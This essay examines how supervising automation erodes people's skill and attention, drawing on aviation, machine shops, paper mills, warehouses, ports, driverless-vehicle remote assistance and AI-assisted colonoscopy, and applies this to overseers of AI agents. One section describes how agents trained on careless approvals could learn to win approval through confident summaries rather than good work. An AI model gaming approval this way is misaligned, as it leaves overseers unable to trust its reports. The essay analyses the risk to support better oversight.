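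Accidents are harder to interpret. Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after faulty airspeed readings led the automatic system to hand control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats this as a case of skill degradation, but it quotes a passage from the accident report that cites "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" as a cause. The pilots may never have acquired this skill, so more practice of what they already knew might not have supplied it.

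### Losing track of the current state

Even a fully skilled person can take over badly. Bainbridge noted that people running a plant by hand often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This let them form predictions and decisions about the plant's current state, which general expertise could not replace. Someone who has only been monitoring an automatic process may have to take over without having formed them. Researchers call the resulting slow or poor takeover the out-of-the-loop problem.

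In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning), then made the system fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening. How much control people had kept during the task made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had shifted people from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Skills have little time to fade in a laboratory experiment, so this problem can probably appear long before any skill loss.

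An accountant called in at the fortieth step of an agent's reconciliation faces the same difficulty. The accountant may know bookkeeping perfectly and still not know why the agent matched two payments at step twelve. Time to read the record would help, and most agents allow it, which is an advantage over aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that a process can simply be shut down when stopping it is easy and cheap, and that the hard cases are those where someone must keep it stable. An agent drafting a report can wait while its overseer catches up, but stopping one halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both inconsistent.

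### Rare faults and ready-made answers

Overseers may also stop looking carefully because they rarely find problems. Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to write down the readings did not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit should not be applied to AI agents, because an agent's record is full of events and faults among them are rare.

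Casner and colleagues measured attention more directly by asking pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more errors when they navigated without the computer (*r* = 0.56). The researchers suspect that pilots who don't follow along while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, people who monitor can keep a skill, but only if they do the mental work in parallel. However, the same correlation would appear if some pilots were less attentive in every condition.

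Complacency means failing to check, while automation bias can lead even someone who checks to accept a wrong suggestion. (The altimeter error was different, because the flight director was giving correct guidance and the pilots followed the faulty instrument.) A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. People reviewing an agent's work normally see its answer first, as the accountant does when opening a finished reconciliation.

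*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes these effects as a sequence. Reviewers come to trust the output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, repeated approval requests make their checks reflexive, and over time they may lose the skills they need for review. The paper does not measure this progression. If it is right, oversight can fail well before reviewers lose their skills, and a firm that tested its reviewers could find them competent even though they had stopped checking the work.

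### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply all of this to AI agents. They argue that overseers lose practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, as well as at the task itself. The loss matters most in rare or unfamiliar cases, the ones where a person is supposed to help.

Training could also create a feedback loop. A tired overseer might approve a plan because its summary reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success and uses it to train a later version of the agent, the new version becomes better at winning approval, perhaps through more confident summaries, simpler-looking plans and fewer interruptions. Overseers then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less reliable evidence that the work was good. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as developers measure success by approval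 and approval no longer reflects careful checking.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that is still running. This is a good reply, but the evidence they add is weaker. People's own accounts of struggling to stay attentive describe a difficulty that may still pass, and the early evidence of reduced brain connectivity comes from people writing essays with a language model rather than overseeing an agent.

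They argue that better explanations and logs are only part of the answer, because overseers need judgement to use an explanation, explanations can increase misplaced trust, and no display cures the fatigue of a long session of approvals. The case for better tools seems strongest for loss of awareness, where a clear account of the run would supply much of what the overseer is missing, and weakest for forgotten skills.

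Others expect better-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the progress this requires, and that training on human preferences will not produce it if the raters have stopped checking. They also note that developers are moving from human feedback towards feedback from AI systems, which leaves people with less power to correct the agent. But this shift also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because careless approvals can't harm the next version if nobody trains on them.

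The evidence for the separate links is very uneven. Researchers have measured skills fading without use, pilots flying less precisely when they have had little recent practice, and people making slower decisions after automation fails. The claims that overseeing AI agents causes the same loss of skill, and that this loss makes overseers miss more of an agent's faults, are inferences from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers train models on human feedback and that users prefer models that flatter them. They infer that these combine to form the feedback loop, which they call "potential".

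### When fewer errors get through but more of them go unnoticed

If an agent improves enough, the total number of missed errors can fall even when its overseer has become worse at catching them, so the total doesn't show how much protection has been lost. The following numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of errors the overseer catches | 80% | 40% |
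| Errors caught | 80 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 12 |

Missed errors fall from 2% of tasks to 1.2%, while the share of errors that the overseer misses triples, from 20% to 60%. The first figure tells a client the chance of a mistake in a particular file. It is also the right one for comparing total harm if the number of tasks and the harm from a typical missed error stay the same, but either may change. If the firm gives the better agent 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000, 24 errors get through instead of 20.

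The share of errors the overseer misses matters if the agent gets worse. A faulty update or an unfamiliar kind of account could push the agent's error rate back up to 10%. An overseer who catches 40% of errors would then miss 60 per thousand tasks, three times as many as when the agent was last that bad. A firm that tracked only the number of missed errors would have seen it fall steadily until then.

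Neither figure shows why the catch rate fell. The overseer may have lost skill or stopped paying attention. Or the overseer may be as good as ever, with the better agent now making only the errors that were always hard to spot. Putting some of the old, easier errors back into the queue would help distinguish this last explanation from the other two.

The example also shows why a firm might stop investing in its overseer. Reviewing a thousand tasks used to catch 80 errors and now catches eight, so if the review takes as long as before, the firm spends ten times as much review time per error caught. Bainbridge, by contrast, thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get almost no practice on the job.

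## What happened to skill in automated factories?

Machinists began supervising automatic equipment decades before office workers did. At a conventional lathe or milling machine, a machinist worked from a drawing of a metal part, deciding the order of the cuts and setting how fast the machine turned (the speed) and how fast the tool advanced through the metal (the feed). As the tool wore down, the machinist made small adjustments, some of them unconsciously. American industry took up numerical control in the 1950s. Under this system, a programmer in an office worked out these steps from the drawing and coded them on a tape, which then ran the machine. The operator's official job was to load the metal, start the cycle and take out the finished part.

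### Recording a machinist at work

Machine tools could also be automated by recording a machinist's work instead of programming them from an office. Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, calls this method record-playback and says General Electric demonstrated it in 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape repeated those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Noble compares record-playback to a player piano whose paper roll records a real performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose cards somebody has to punch from a drawing of the pattern.

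Each new or altered part needed a new recording of a machinist cutting it by hand, so a shop using record-playback would always have needed some skilled machinists, but not many. Harry Palmer, a manager at General Electric, called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and its promoters expected unskilled operators to handle the production runs. Record-playback would probably have preserved skill in a small group while removing it from most other machining jobs.

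General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted a large order for numerical control equipment. Noble argues that the main obstacle to record-playback was that it left machinists in charge. The company had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and a steel firm had complained to it that operators were deciding how many rolls the mill finished in a day. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications there, objected that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist".

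The company had other reasons too. The demonstration system was unfinished, contained about 200 electronic tubes, and reproduced any error in the template that guided the recording. The US Air Force, the only customer powerful enough to push such a technology onto machine builders, was beginning to want shapes that nobody could cut by hand. Noble replies that machinists could already do more than 90% of the industry's metalworking. If so, the Air Force's needs were a poor reason for everyone else to give up record-playback, but this doesn't show that record-playback would have been cheaper. Noble meant his book as a contribution to the labour movement, and one of the system's inventors gave his explanation thirty years later. The testimony is good evidence that managers cared about control, but it is harder to say whether control was the deciding reason.

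### Who was allowed to change the program

Under numerical control, an operator who could write or edit the tape still planned the cutting, but many large manufacturers prevented operators from doing either. Managers at TRW in Cleveland kept them away from the programs altogether. At the Torrin Company in Connecticut, supervisors told interviewers that operators would not understand the programming language. When the interviewers pointed out that operators were already reading the tapes to catch programmers' errors, the supervisors conceded, "We don't want people on the floor making programs." According to Noble, a 1978 survey of two dozen firms by MIT's Center for Policy Alternatives found "a definite thrust toward deskilling" among operators.

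A prototype machinist at Boeing who was used to planning a part from start to finish said that on a numerically controlled mill he felt "like my head's asleep". When he returned to a conventional machine, he "worked like crazy" to get over the experience. The automated mill seems to have required less of his skill without causing him to lose it.

The new machines needed more help from operators than managers had expected. Castings varied, cutters wore down and tapes contained mistakes. John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at Westinghouse, described a tape with 80 positions that skipped from the 39th to the 41st. He was supposed to send it back to the programmer, which would have taken about two hours, but he put in the missing step himself. Another tape moved the table while a two-inch drill was seven inches deep in the metal. The drill flew fifty feet down the shop and knocked off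 a helper's hat. Glavin thought "this might kill me" and decided to learn how the tapes worked.

Noble reports that managers at TRW, Boeing and elsewhere eventually raised operators' pay and job grades, because careless or unskilled operators could ruin valuable parts and damage the machines. More often, firms paid operators extra unofficially without changing their job grade. Although their official job was to load and unload a machine, these operators had to read a program, foresee what it would do and override it when it was wrong, which is close to what an overseer of an AI agent has to do.

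### Small shops and national averages

Many of Noble's examples come from aircraft firms and other big manufacturers. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, two writers questioned how far those examples generalise. B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that aerospace-style bureaucracies, which separated programming from cutting, had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. He said most of the effect was in job shops, which make small batches to order. Kuttner was well placed to know about job shops, but he was not a neutral judge of the technology. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

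Surveys of plants support part of this objection. Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, studied American plants of various sizes and found white-collar and blue-collar workers sharing control of programmable machines. Kelley's follow-up, *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 industries. It compared plants that let machining workers take on programming with plants that didn't. Workers tended to have the most opportunity to program in small plants belonging to small firms, and neither the technology nor the product market explained this.

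The length of a production run still partly explains who writes the programs. Later machines had their own computers (computer numerical control, or CNC), so a machinist could write a program at the machine's console. *Human Touch*, an article in the trade magazine *Cutting Tool Engineering*, explains that in shops making only a few parts per job, one person usually programs, sets up and runs each job. Shops with long runs don't want to tie up a half-million-dollar machine while somebody edits a program on it. The article cites one estimate that machinists write programs at the machine in 60% of shops with CNC equipment. The share of operators who write programs is probably lower, because small shops count as much as large ones in that figure but employ fewer people.

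The best evidence on how numerical control affected skill across a whole industry is Keefe's *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (1991). It used wage surveys to trace 57 machining jobs in the American nonelectrical machinery industry over thirty years as the technology spread. Depending on the measure, skill levels either fell by 1% or did not change significantly. The result supports neither side of the old debate over whether automation lowers or raises workers' skill.

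An average like this could be small because the technology had not reached everyone. Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, put the numerically controlled share of American machine tools at 40%. If the whole 1% fall were concentrated in two-fifths of the workers, their fall would be about 2.5%, which is still small. The average could also hide large losses in some plants and gains in others, as one would expect from Kelley's survey. Wage surveys would probably also miss unofficial skills, such as Glavin's ability to read tapes. Neither Keefe nor Kelley tested operators at a conventional machine, so their results can't show skill loss.

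### Paper mills move to the control room

A paper mill runs continuously, so its operators have to judge the process as it runs rather than measure a finished part, as a machinist would. Before computers, they did this by working near the equipment. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes what happened when mills moved this work to screens. At a mill she calls Piney Wood, operators sat in a carpeted room and read coloured numbers and graphics on terminals.

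Zuboff calls the older kind of knowledge action-centred skill. People acquire it by doing the work and responding to physical cues, and may be unable to put it into words. Managers who spoke of the "art" of running a plant meant this kind of skill. Work at a screen requires what she calls intellective skill, the ability to reason from symbols to the things they stand for. An operator standing next to a failing pump may recognise the sound at once, while an operator in the control room sees a pressure reading fall and has to work out whether the cause is the pump, a closed valve or a faulty sensor.

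Operators who worked at screens also became less sure of what they had done. Typing a command at a terminal did not give them the assurance they got from opening a valve by hand. Zuboff expresses the resulting worry as "Have I done anything? How can I be sure?"

Zuboff distinguishes between using computers to automate work, by having the machine do it, and using them to "informate" work, by making events visible that people could not see before. A computer that controls a process can do both, because it also produces a record of the process. If an employer automates but keeps the new information for managers, operators lose their contact with the process and get little in return. An employer can instead give operators the information and train them to interpret it. At one paper mill, production workers could at first see the same cost and price figures as their managers, and they used them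 to make very profitable changes.

A review in the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Zuboff expected the need for efficiency to make most companies involve their employees in solving problems. Braverman had expected competition to make companies do the opposite. Dougherty (1998), in *New Technologies and Work Organization*, compares Zuboff's findings with those of Stephen Vallas and John Beck, who also studied several paper mills. Zuboff's workers were disoriented at first, but some achieved a new mastery of the process. Vallas and Beck found that knowledge and skill moved from workers to managers and engineers. Similar technology in the same industry could evidently have either result, so the mill studies don't settle the disagreement between Zuboff and Braverman.

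These studies were qualitative, so they don't show what share of operators made the change successfully. The operators who did had worked beside the mill's equipment before they monitored it on screens, and could connect a number to a particular machine. Their success is only weak evidence that someone who started in the control room would learn as much.

### Breakdowns, repair and robots

Automation shifted some skill from operators to maintenance workers. In case studies published in 1984, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that programmable automation made maintenance more challenging, while running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one. In the 1950s, Bright had found little increase in skill requirements even for repair staff, so the shift may have come as electronics spread. Noble reports that managers at Caterpillar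 wanted to reduce the skills of maintenance workers, just as they had reduced those of operators.

Other people came to depend on whoever could deal with a breakdown. A foreman at Hamilton Standard, an aircraft-parts maker in Connecticut, admitted that he couldn't even start the machines he managed, but said this didn't matter because he knew whom to call when something went wrong. Noble also quotes a supervisor there who wanted to take every decision about overriding the program away from operators, yet insisted, "I need guys out there who can think". A manager can oversee equipment he doesn't understand as long as he can call on someone who does, but that plant had halved its direct shop-floor workforce between 1969 and 1979.

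*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) suggests how widely such cuts spread. It compares industries that were more and less exposed to CNC between 1970 and 2010, based on the types of machine tool they used at the start. The more exposed industries raised labour productivity and employed fewer production workers. Some workers moved from metal manufacturing to other manufacturing, and some went back to school to retrain, while union members were shielded from the job losses. The study doesn't measure skill, but an industry can lose know-how when experienced workers leave, even if those who stay are just as skilled as before.

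NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation*, a summary of the same research, notes that installing, programming and repairing CNC equipment still takes highly skilled workers. If an employer assigns all of that work to separate departments, the machine's operator gets no practice in it.

Robots have not taken over all the manual work either. Some manufacturing tasks remain hard to robotise because operators have to adjust their thinking, perception and movements as they go, according to *Improving Welding Robotization via Operator Skill Identification, Modeling, and Human-Machine Collaboration* (Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out an experimental protocol for modelling manual skill digitally, so that machines can do more of this work. Record-playback rested on a similar idea, and Noble notes that it survived for decades in robotics after machine-tool makers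 had dropped it. Engineers who want to copy a skill need someone who still has it. The welding project does not follow what happens to the welders' own abilities afterwards.

Outside suppliers now also influence how much control a machinist has. Myers studied a shop-floor product from the vendor MachineTech. Problems that required changes to the software itself were harder to get fixed before MachineTech hired a product lead who visited customers' shops and interviewed machinists. The interviews gave machinists a direct, if infrequent, say in the product's design. An employer that wants its operators to understand and adjust a system may therefore need the vendor's cooperation.

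### Scrapped parts and silent errors

In both machining and papermaking, the operators who stayed competent were mostly those who could change the program, had to deal with its failures, or had the training and information to understand what the equipment was doing. The type of machine mattered less. Armstrong and Shah saw employers exercise similar discretion when using generative AI. By analogy, an overseer who specifies an agent's task, corrects its plan and repairs its failed runs is in much the same position as a job-shop machinist, while one who only approves finished files has the job TRW's managers intended for their operators.

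The analogy is weaker for noticing errors, because an agent's mistakes can be less visible than a machine's. Bad programs in a machine shop broke tools and spoiled parts, often within minutes and in front of the operator. Glavin learned to read tapes because the mistakes in them could hurt him, and managers raised operators' pay because scrap and idle machines were expensive. The agent in the fruit-fly laboratory produced a number within the accepted tolerance, and nothing broke. If an agent matches the wrong payments in a client's accounts, the mistake may surface in an audit a year later, or never. Meanwhile, the reviewer learns nothing from it, and the firm has no reason to regret hiring someone cheaper. Employers may therefore be slower to see the need for skilled overseers than they were to see the need for skilled operators, except in work such as software, where some faults make a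 program crash.

Learning to supervise agents may be easier in one respect than learning to run an automated paper mill. Mill operators had to replace knowledge gained through their senses with reasoning about symbols, whereas accountants and programmers already worked with symbols before agents arrived, so they don't have to learn to read a new kind of evidence. But like the operators in the control room, they have to work out from a record what happened in a process they didn't carry out themselves.

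## What happened to skill in automated warehouses and transport?

Machinists and paper-mill operators at least ran the equipment, even where managers tried to stop them from changing what it did. In many warehouses, software instead chooses a worker's next task, sets the pace and records the result. Work at ports and driverless-vehicle companies is more like overseeing AI agents, because one person at a desk may look after many machines.

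### Pickers who follow the software

*The Future of Warehouse Work* (Gutelius and Theodore, 2019) draws on interviews with consultants, retailers, logistics contractors and technology suppliers about new equipment in American warehouses. Much of this equipment was for order picking, or collecting the items in each order. In voice-directed picking, workers hear the next location through a headset. Some mobile robots lead the worker through the aisles, setting the walking speed and giving constant feedback on performance. Other systems bring the goods to a workstation, so the picker hardly walks.

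Most warehouse jobs required no more than a high-school diploma, but experience still helped. Newcomers found the handheld scanners' menus and the aisle numbering confusing. One retailer that bought Kiva, a robotic system with a much simpler interface, found that temporary workers became productive after very little training. Braverman used shorter training as evidence that a distiller's job had lost skill, and by the same reasoning it is evidence that warehouse work lost skill too.

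Forklift drivers are often among the best-paid warehouse workers below supervisor, which gives employers a reason to replace them. But driverless forklifts are expensive and bad at placing pallets precisely. Gutelius and Theodore suggest that the machines might carry pallets across the floor while drivers only lift them into and out of the racks. They count this as possible deskilling, although the remaining drivers would spend all day on the most difficult part of the old job.

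Knowledge of where things are has also moved into software. *Remote Control*, a study of Amazon's logistics, describes a "chaotic material order" in the company's warehouses that results from tracing every item and managing the work by algorithm. A picker can hardly learn the shelves in such a warehouse. Delfanti's *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism*, based on interviews with Amazon workers and managers, describes algorithms that both assign tasks and monitor the people doing them. Workers also cannot easily use their position to hold up the flow, because the software can re-route orders around sabotage, according to Delfanti's *The Warehouse*.

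Pickers also see very little of the process they are part of. Gutelius and Theodore's interviewees admitted that warehouses commonly release too many orders at once, which causes congestion and lowers the pickers' productivity. Pickers cannot see the queue of orders behind the congestion, and machine-paced work gives them few chances to sort the problem out with colleagues. Amazon also introduced MissionRacer, a video game in which pickers compete to assemble orders fastest. The employer supplied this game, whereas the machine operators Burawoy worked with in Chicago had made up their own.

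None of this research tested pickers' skills before and after the software arrived, so it shows that the jobs came to require less skill but not that the pickers lost any. Not every warehouse had changed, either. In 2019, at least a third of American warehouses lacked the management software that most of these systems need.

### Truck drivers with electronic logs

Long-distance truck drivers have lost discretion while doing much the same work. The sociologist Karen Levy began studying them in 2011 after hearing that the US government planned to require electronic monitoring of driving hours, as Levy recalls in New America's *In it for the Long Haul*. Levy interviewed drivers at truck stops, met regulators and managers, and sat in on meetings. According to a review of the resulting book in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, Levy found that electronic logs disrupted old norms about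 drivers' independence and their knowledge of the road.

Truck drivers still have to handle the truck, so their job has lost much less complexity than autonomy. Fleet management systems also send dispatchers data about each truck's location and the driver's behaviour, which dispatchers who have never driven a truck can now use to judge experienced drivers.

Better records have not clearly made trucking safer. In Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Data Driven*, Levy says that crash rates and deaths rose after the government made electronic monitoring compulsory. One reason Levy gives is rigidity, since a driver who runs even slightly over the permitted time is now in violation. The rise could also have other causes, such as changes in traffic. But a log records driving time and not fatigue, so a dispatcher who relies on it may overlook what the driver knows.

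### Who fixes the robots?

Warehouse robots create some supervisory work because someone has to maintain them and clear their faults. A company could train its pickers to do this, but Gutelius and Theodore found little evidence that companies were doing so. If the robots are leased, the leasing company may monitor and maintain them remotely. When a robotic arm needs human help to learn how to grasp an object, that help also tends to come from people offsite. Amazon had proposed retraining 100,000 employees for more technical jobs, but Gutelius and Theodore doubted that firms with thinner margins would pay for anything similar.

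That was a judgement about the industry in 2019, not a count of jobs. Researchers have written far more about pickers than about robot technicians. There is little public evidence on how many robots each technician covers, how often the robots fail, or whether technicians ever picked orders by hand.

### Crane operators at a desk

Ports offer better evidence. Four of the ten largest American container ports use automated equipment to move containers, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. At automated terminals, crane operators often work from an office, watching camera feeds.

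The number of cranes one operator covers depends on the type of crane. ABB, which sells crane automation, says one operator covers around 25 of the stacking cranes that arrange containers in the yard, because the operator mostly deals with exceptions. The cranes that load and unload ships usually have one operator each, since much of that work still needs manual control. In a video described in Port Technology's *Watch ABB’s Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*, an operator at Long Beach said that three desks there were "babysitting 32 cranes", or about 11 per desk. An ABB representative told Myszka and Opłocki in 2025 that fewer than a handful of people managed 54 stacking cranes at a Rotterdam terminal. All these numbers come from ABB or its promotional material, and none of them measures how often a crane needs help.

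Crane drivers can move to a desk and still drive the cranes themselves. The port company DP World wants its drivers at Fremantle, in Australia, to work from a nearby building instead of their cabins. *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union* (Banks-Smith, 2026) describes a plan in which they would operate the cranes manually by joystick, with some driver-assist features and no expected job losses. The union argued that this amounted to automation under its agreement with the company, but it lost, according to the trade report *A win for remote crane operation* (2026). The ruling was about a contract, but the difference between remote control and automation also matters for skill. A driver at the Fremantle desk would practise on every container, while someone watching 25 stacking cranes practises only when one stops.

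Working from a remote desk changes what a crane operator can perceive. Karvonen, Koskinen and Haggren (2012), in *Enhancing the user experience of the crane operator*, studied conventional and remote crane work through 12 interviews and observations, and found more sources of uncertainty in remote operation. They recommended giving operators a coherent view of the work and a realistic feel of the crane. *The Impacts of Different Work Locations and Levels of Automation* (2022) found both good and bad effects in interviews with eight Indonesian operators who had done both kinds of work. Some of the port officials and others GAO interviewed said that rain or fog can obscure a camera's view when a person in the cabin might still see.

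At least some of today's remote operators know the manual job. Ben den Otter, who moved from a cabin to a control room in Rotterdam, found it hard to leave the crane alone. "You want to interfere, you want to take over," he said in another ABB video, which Port Technology's *Watch Part Two of ABB’s #RemoteCraneOperators Series* describes. He fits Bainbridge's description of a generation that relies on skills from earlier manual work. His successors may learn on a simulator and get less practice. Magazine Industry USA's *Quay crane automation targets port efficiency gains* describes a system that lets a smaller group of operators share the supervision of several ship-loading cranes.

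Dealing with exceptions can take a lot of skill, partly because the tools are poor. Saanen and Shirzad write in *Human-Machine Interfaces* that control systems at automated terminals give little support when something unexpected happens. The controller has to piece the situation together from several systems, which they say takes "mastermind skills". A better display would make this job easier and perhaps safer, but it would also count as deskilling.

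There is very little evidence on how well crane operators take over from automation. GAO looked for studies and data on the effects of port automation and found too little to draw broad conclusions, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, companies, unions and other organisations. A few of them said automated terminals need more people with mechanical and computing skills. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Exceptions that need a person may contribute to this, but the report has no measurements of how quickly or how well people resolved them.

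### Remote help for driverless vehicles

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American driverless-vehicle companies about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the trucking company Aurora's specialists give a truck information or advice when it requests help, but cannot drive it. Most of the other companies described the same arrangement. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

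When a Motional vehicle can't interpret unusual traffic controls, it stops and sends a remote human agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the driving software then checks whether it can follow the path safely. According to Waymo's letter, its exchanges usually last seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another vehicle. These agents have not been following the journey, so every request puts them in the position that causes the out-of-the-loop problem. The companies respond that the vehicle keeps driving itself, or stops safely, while it waits.

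Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to say how many agents were on duty. It had about 70 at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. These figures don't show how often agents step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose that number. Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If so, agents spend part of their time on answers that make no difference, and probably learn little from them.

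Nearly all these workers have driven a car, whereas many supervisors of automation have never done the task they oversee. However, they may not have driven the kind of vehicle they are helping. Aurora retrained some of its commercially licensed truck drivers for the role, but applicants need only an ordinary driving licence and five years of driving history. Tesla prefers people with ride-hailing or similar experience. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with Philippine licences, and Senator Markey's office objects that they have not passed an American driving test. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules. How much driving experience matters depends on the request, since anyone can check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, but suggesting a way around an obstacle takes some knowledge of driving.

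The training is fairly substantial, at least on paper. Motional's takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months, using recordings of real events. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for later training, so its staff can learn of their mistakes. No federal standard governs the role, and working conditions vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures agents' speed as well as their accuracy, which could reward haste.

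All of this describes the companies' policies rather than their results. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined Waymo's training and procedures in 2025, but Waymo's letter gives no error rate. Motional said remote help had never contributed to a crash or near-miss in its operations, while Waymo and May Mobility kept their answers to that question confidential.

Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to a summary by Senator Markey's office. This is the clearest public case of an agent giving a wrong answer. Every company had told the senator that its software would reject dangerous advice, but that safeguard failed here. One incident does not show how often agents are wrong, or whether this one lacked knowledge, attention or up-to-date information.

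Sometimes remote help is not enough. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that many incidents with stranded driverless vehicles needed first responders, either to get remote assistance or to disable the self-driving system by hand. Better displays may help in some other cases. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles for hazards reported better awareness with touch cues than with a purely visual display, and no added workload. Both measures were questionnaires, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have intervened better.

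### Exceptions and the whole process

Waymo's remote assistance staff can get very different practice depending on their role. An ordinary agent may answer one question about one vehicle and never learn how the trip ended. Members of the Event Response Team deal with collisions, the police, passengers and towing, and collect the data for the official report. They probably learn far more about how the vehicles fail, because their cases vary and they see more of what happened.

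Workers seem to need both varied tasks and a view of the whole process to keep their skills. Someone watching 25 cranes that rarely stop can see much of the yard but gets little practice at fixing problems. A remote agent who answers a different question every minute gets plenty of practice at judging scenes, but not at working out what led to them. This is an inference from what the jobs involve, as no study in logistics has tested whether people in broader roles keep more skill.

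The mix of exceptions also changes as the machines improve. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, because the vehicles had become better at avoiding obstacles themselves. Motional uses staff-reviewed plans as training data, so the staff help to remove the cases they handle most often. The remaining cases may need more judgement, and new staff will have had fewer easy cases to learn from.

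Someone who approves single steps for a pool of AI agents does much the same job as an ordinary Waymo agent, but with fewer safeguards against a careless approval. A driverless car checks the human agent's advice against its sensor data and is supposed to reject dangerous suggestions. An AI agent that needs an accountant's approval to post a payment will usually post it to the client's books once the accountant agrees.

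## Do professionals lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Evidence about skill loss is more direct for doctors who perform colonoscopies than for crane operators or remote vehicle staff. These doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can now draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth. If doctors come to depend on the boxes, their detection rate should fall when the software is off.

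### Polish doctors on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a fall at four Polish centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept working with and without it. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

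Endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when they worked without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be anywhere from slight to serious. Budzyń and colleagues call this deskilling, although it would be a case of skill loss.

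The doctors were probably missing smaller or less dangerous growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), and eight cancers, up from six. Both are rare, though, so a change in either could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

The main objection is that AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might find less. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, but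 more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found the odds of detecting an adenoma 31% lower than before. They had less information about why patients had come, which was unknown for more than a third of them.

The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% rate before they had AI, though this difference could be chance. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, such software had raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be low. Or the doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the software could not make up for it.

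Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. On that explanation, AI seems to add about three percentage points within the second period (25.3% with AI against 22.4% without) only because the doctors were doing worse without it than they used to. They conclude that a trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI could overstate the software's benefit.

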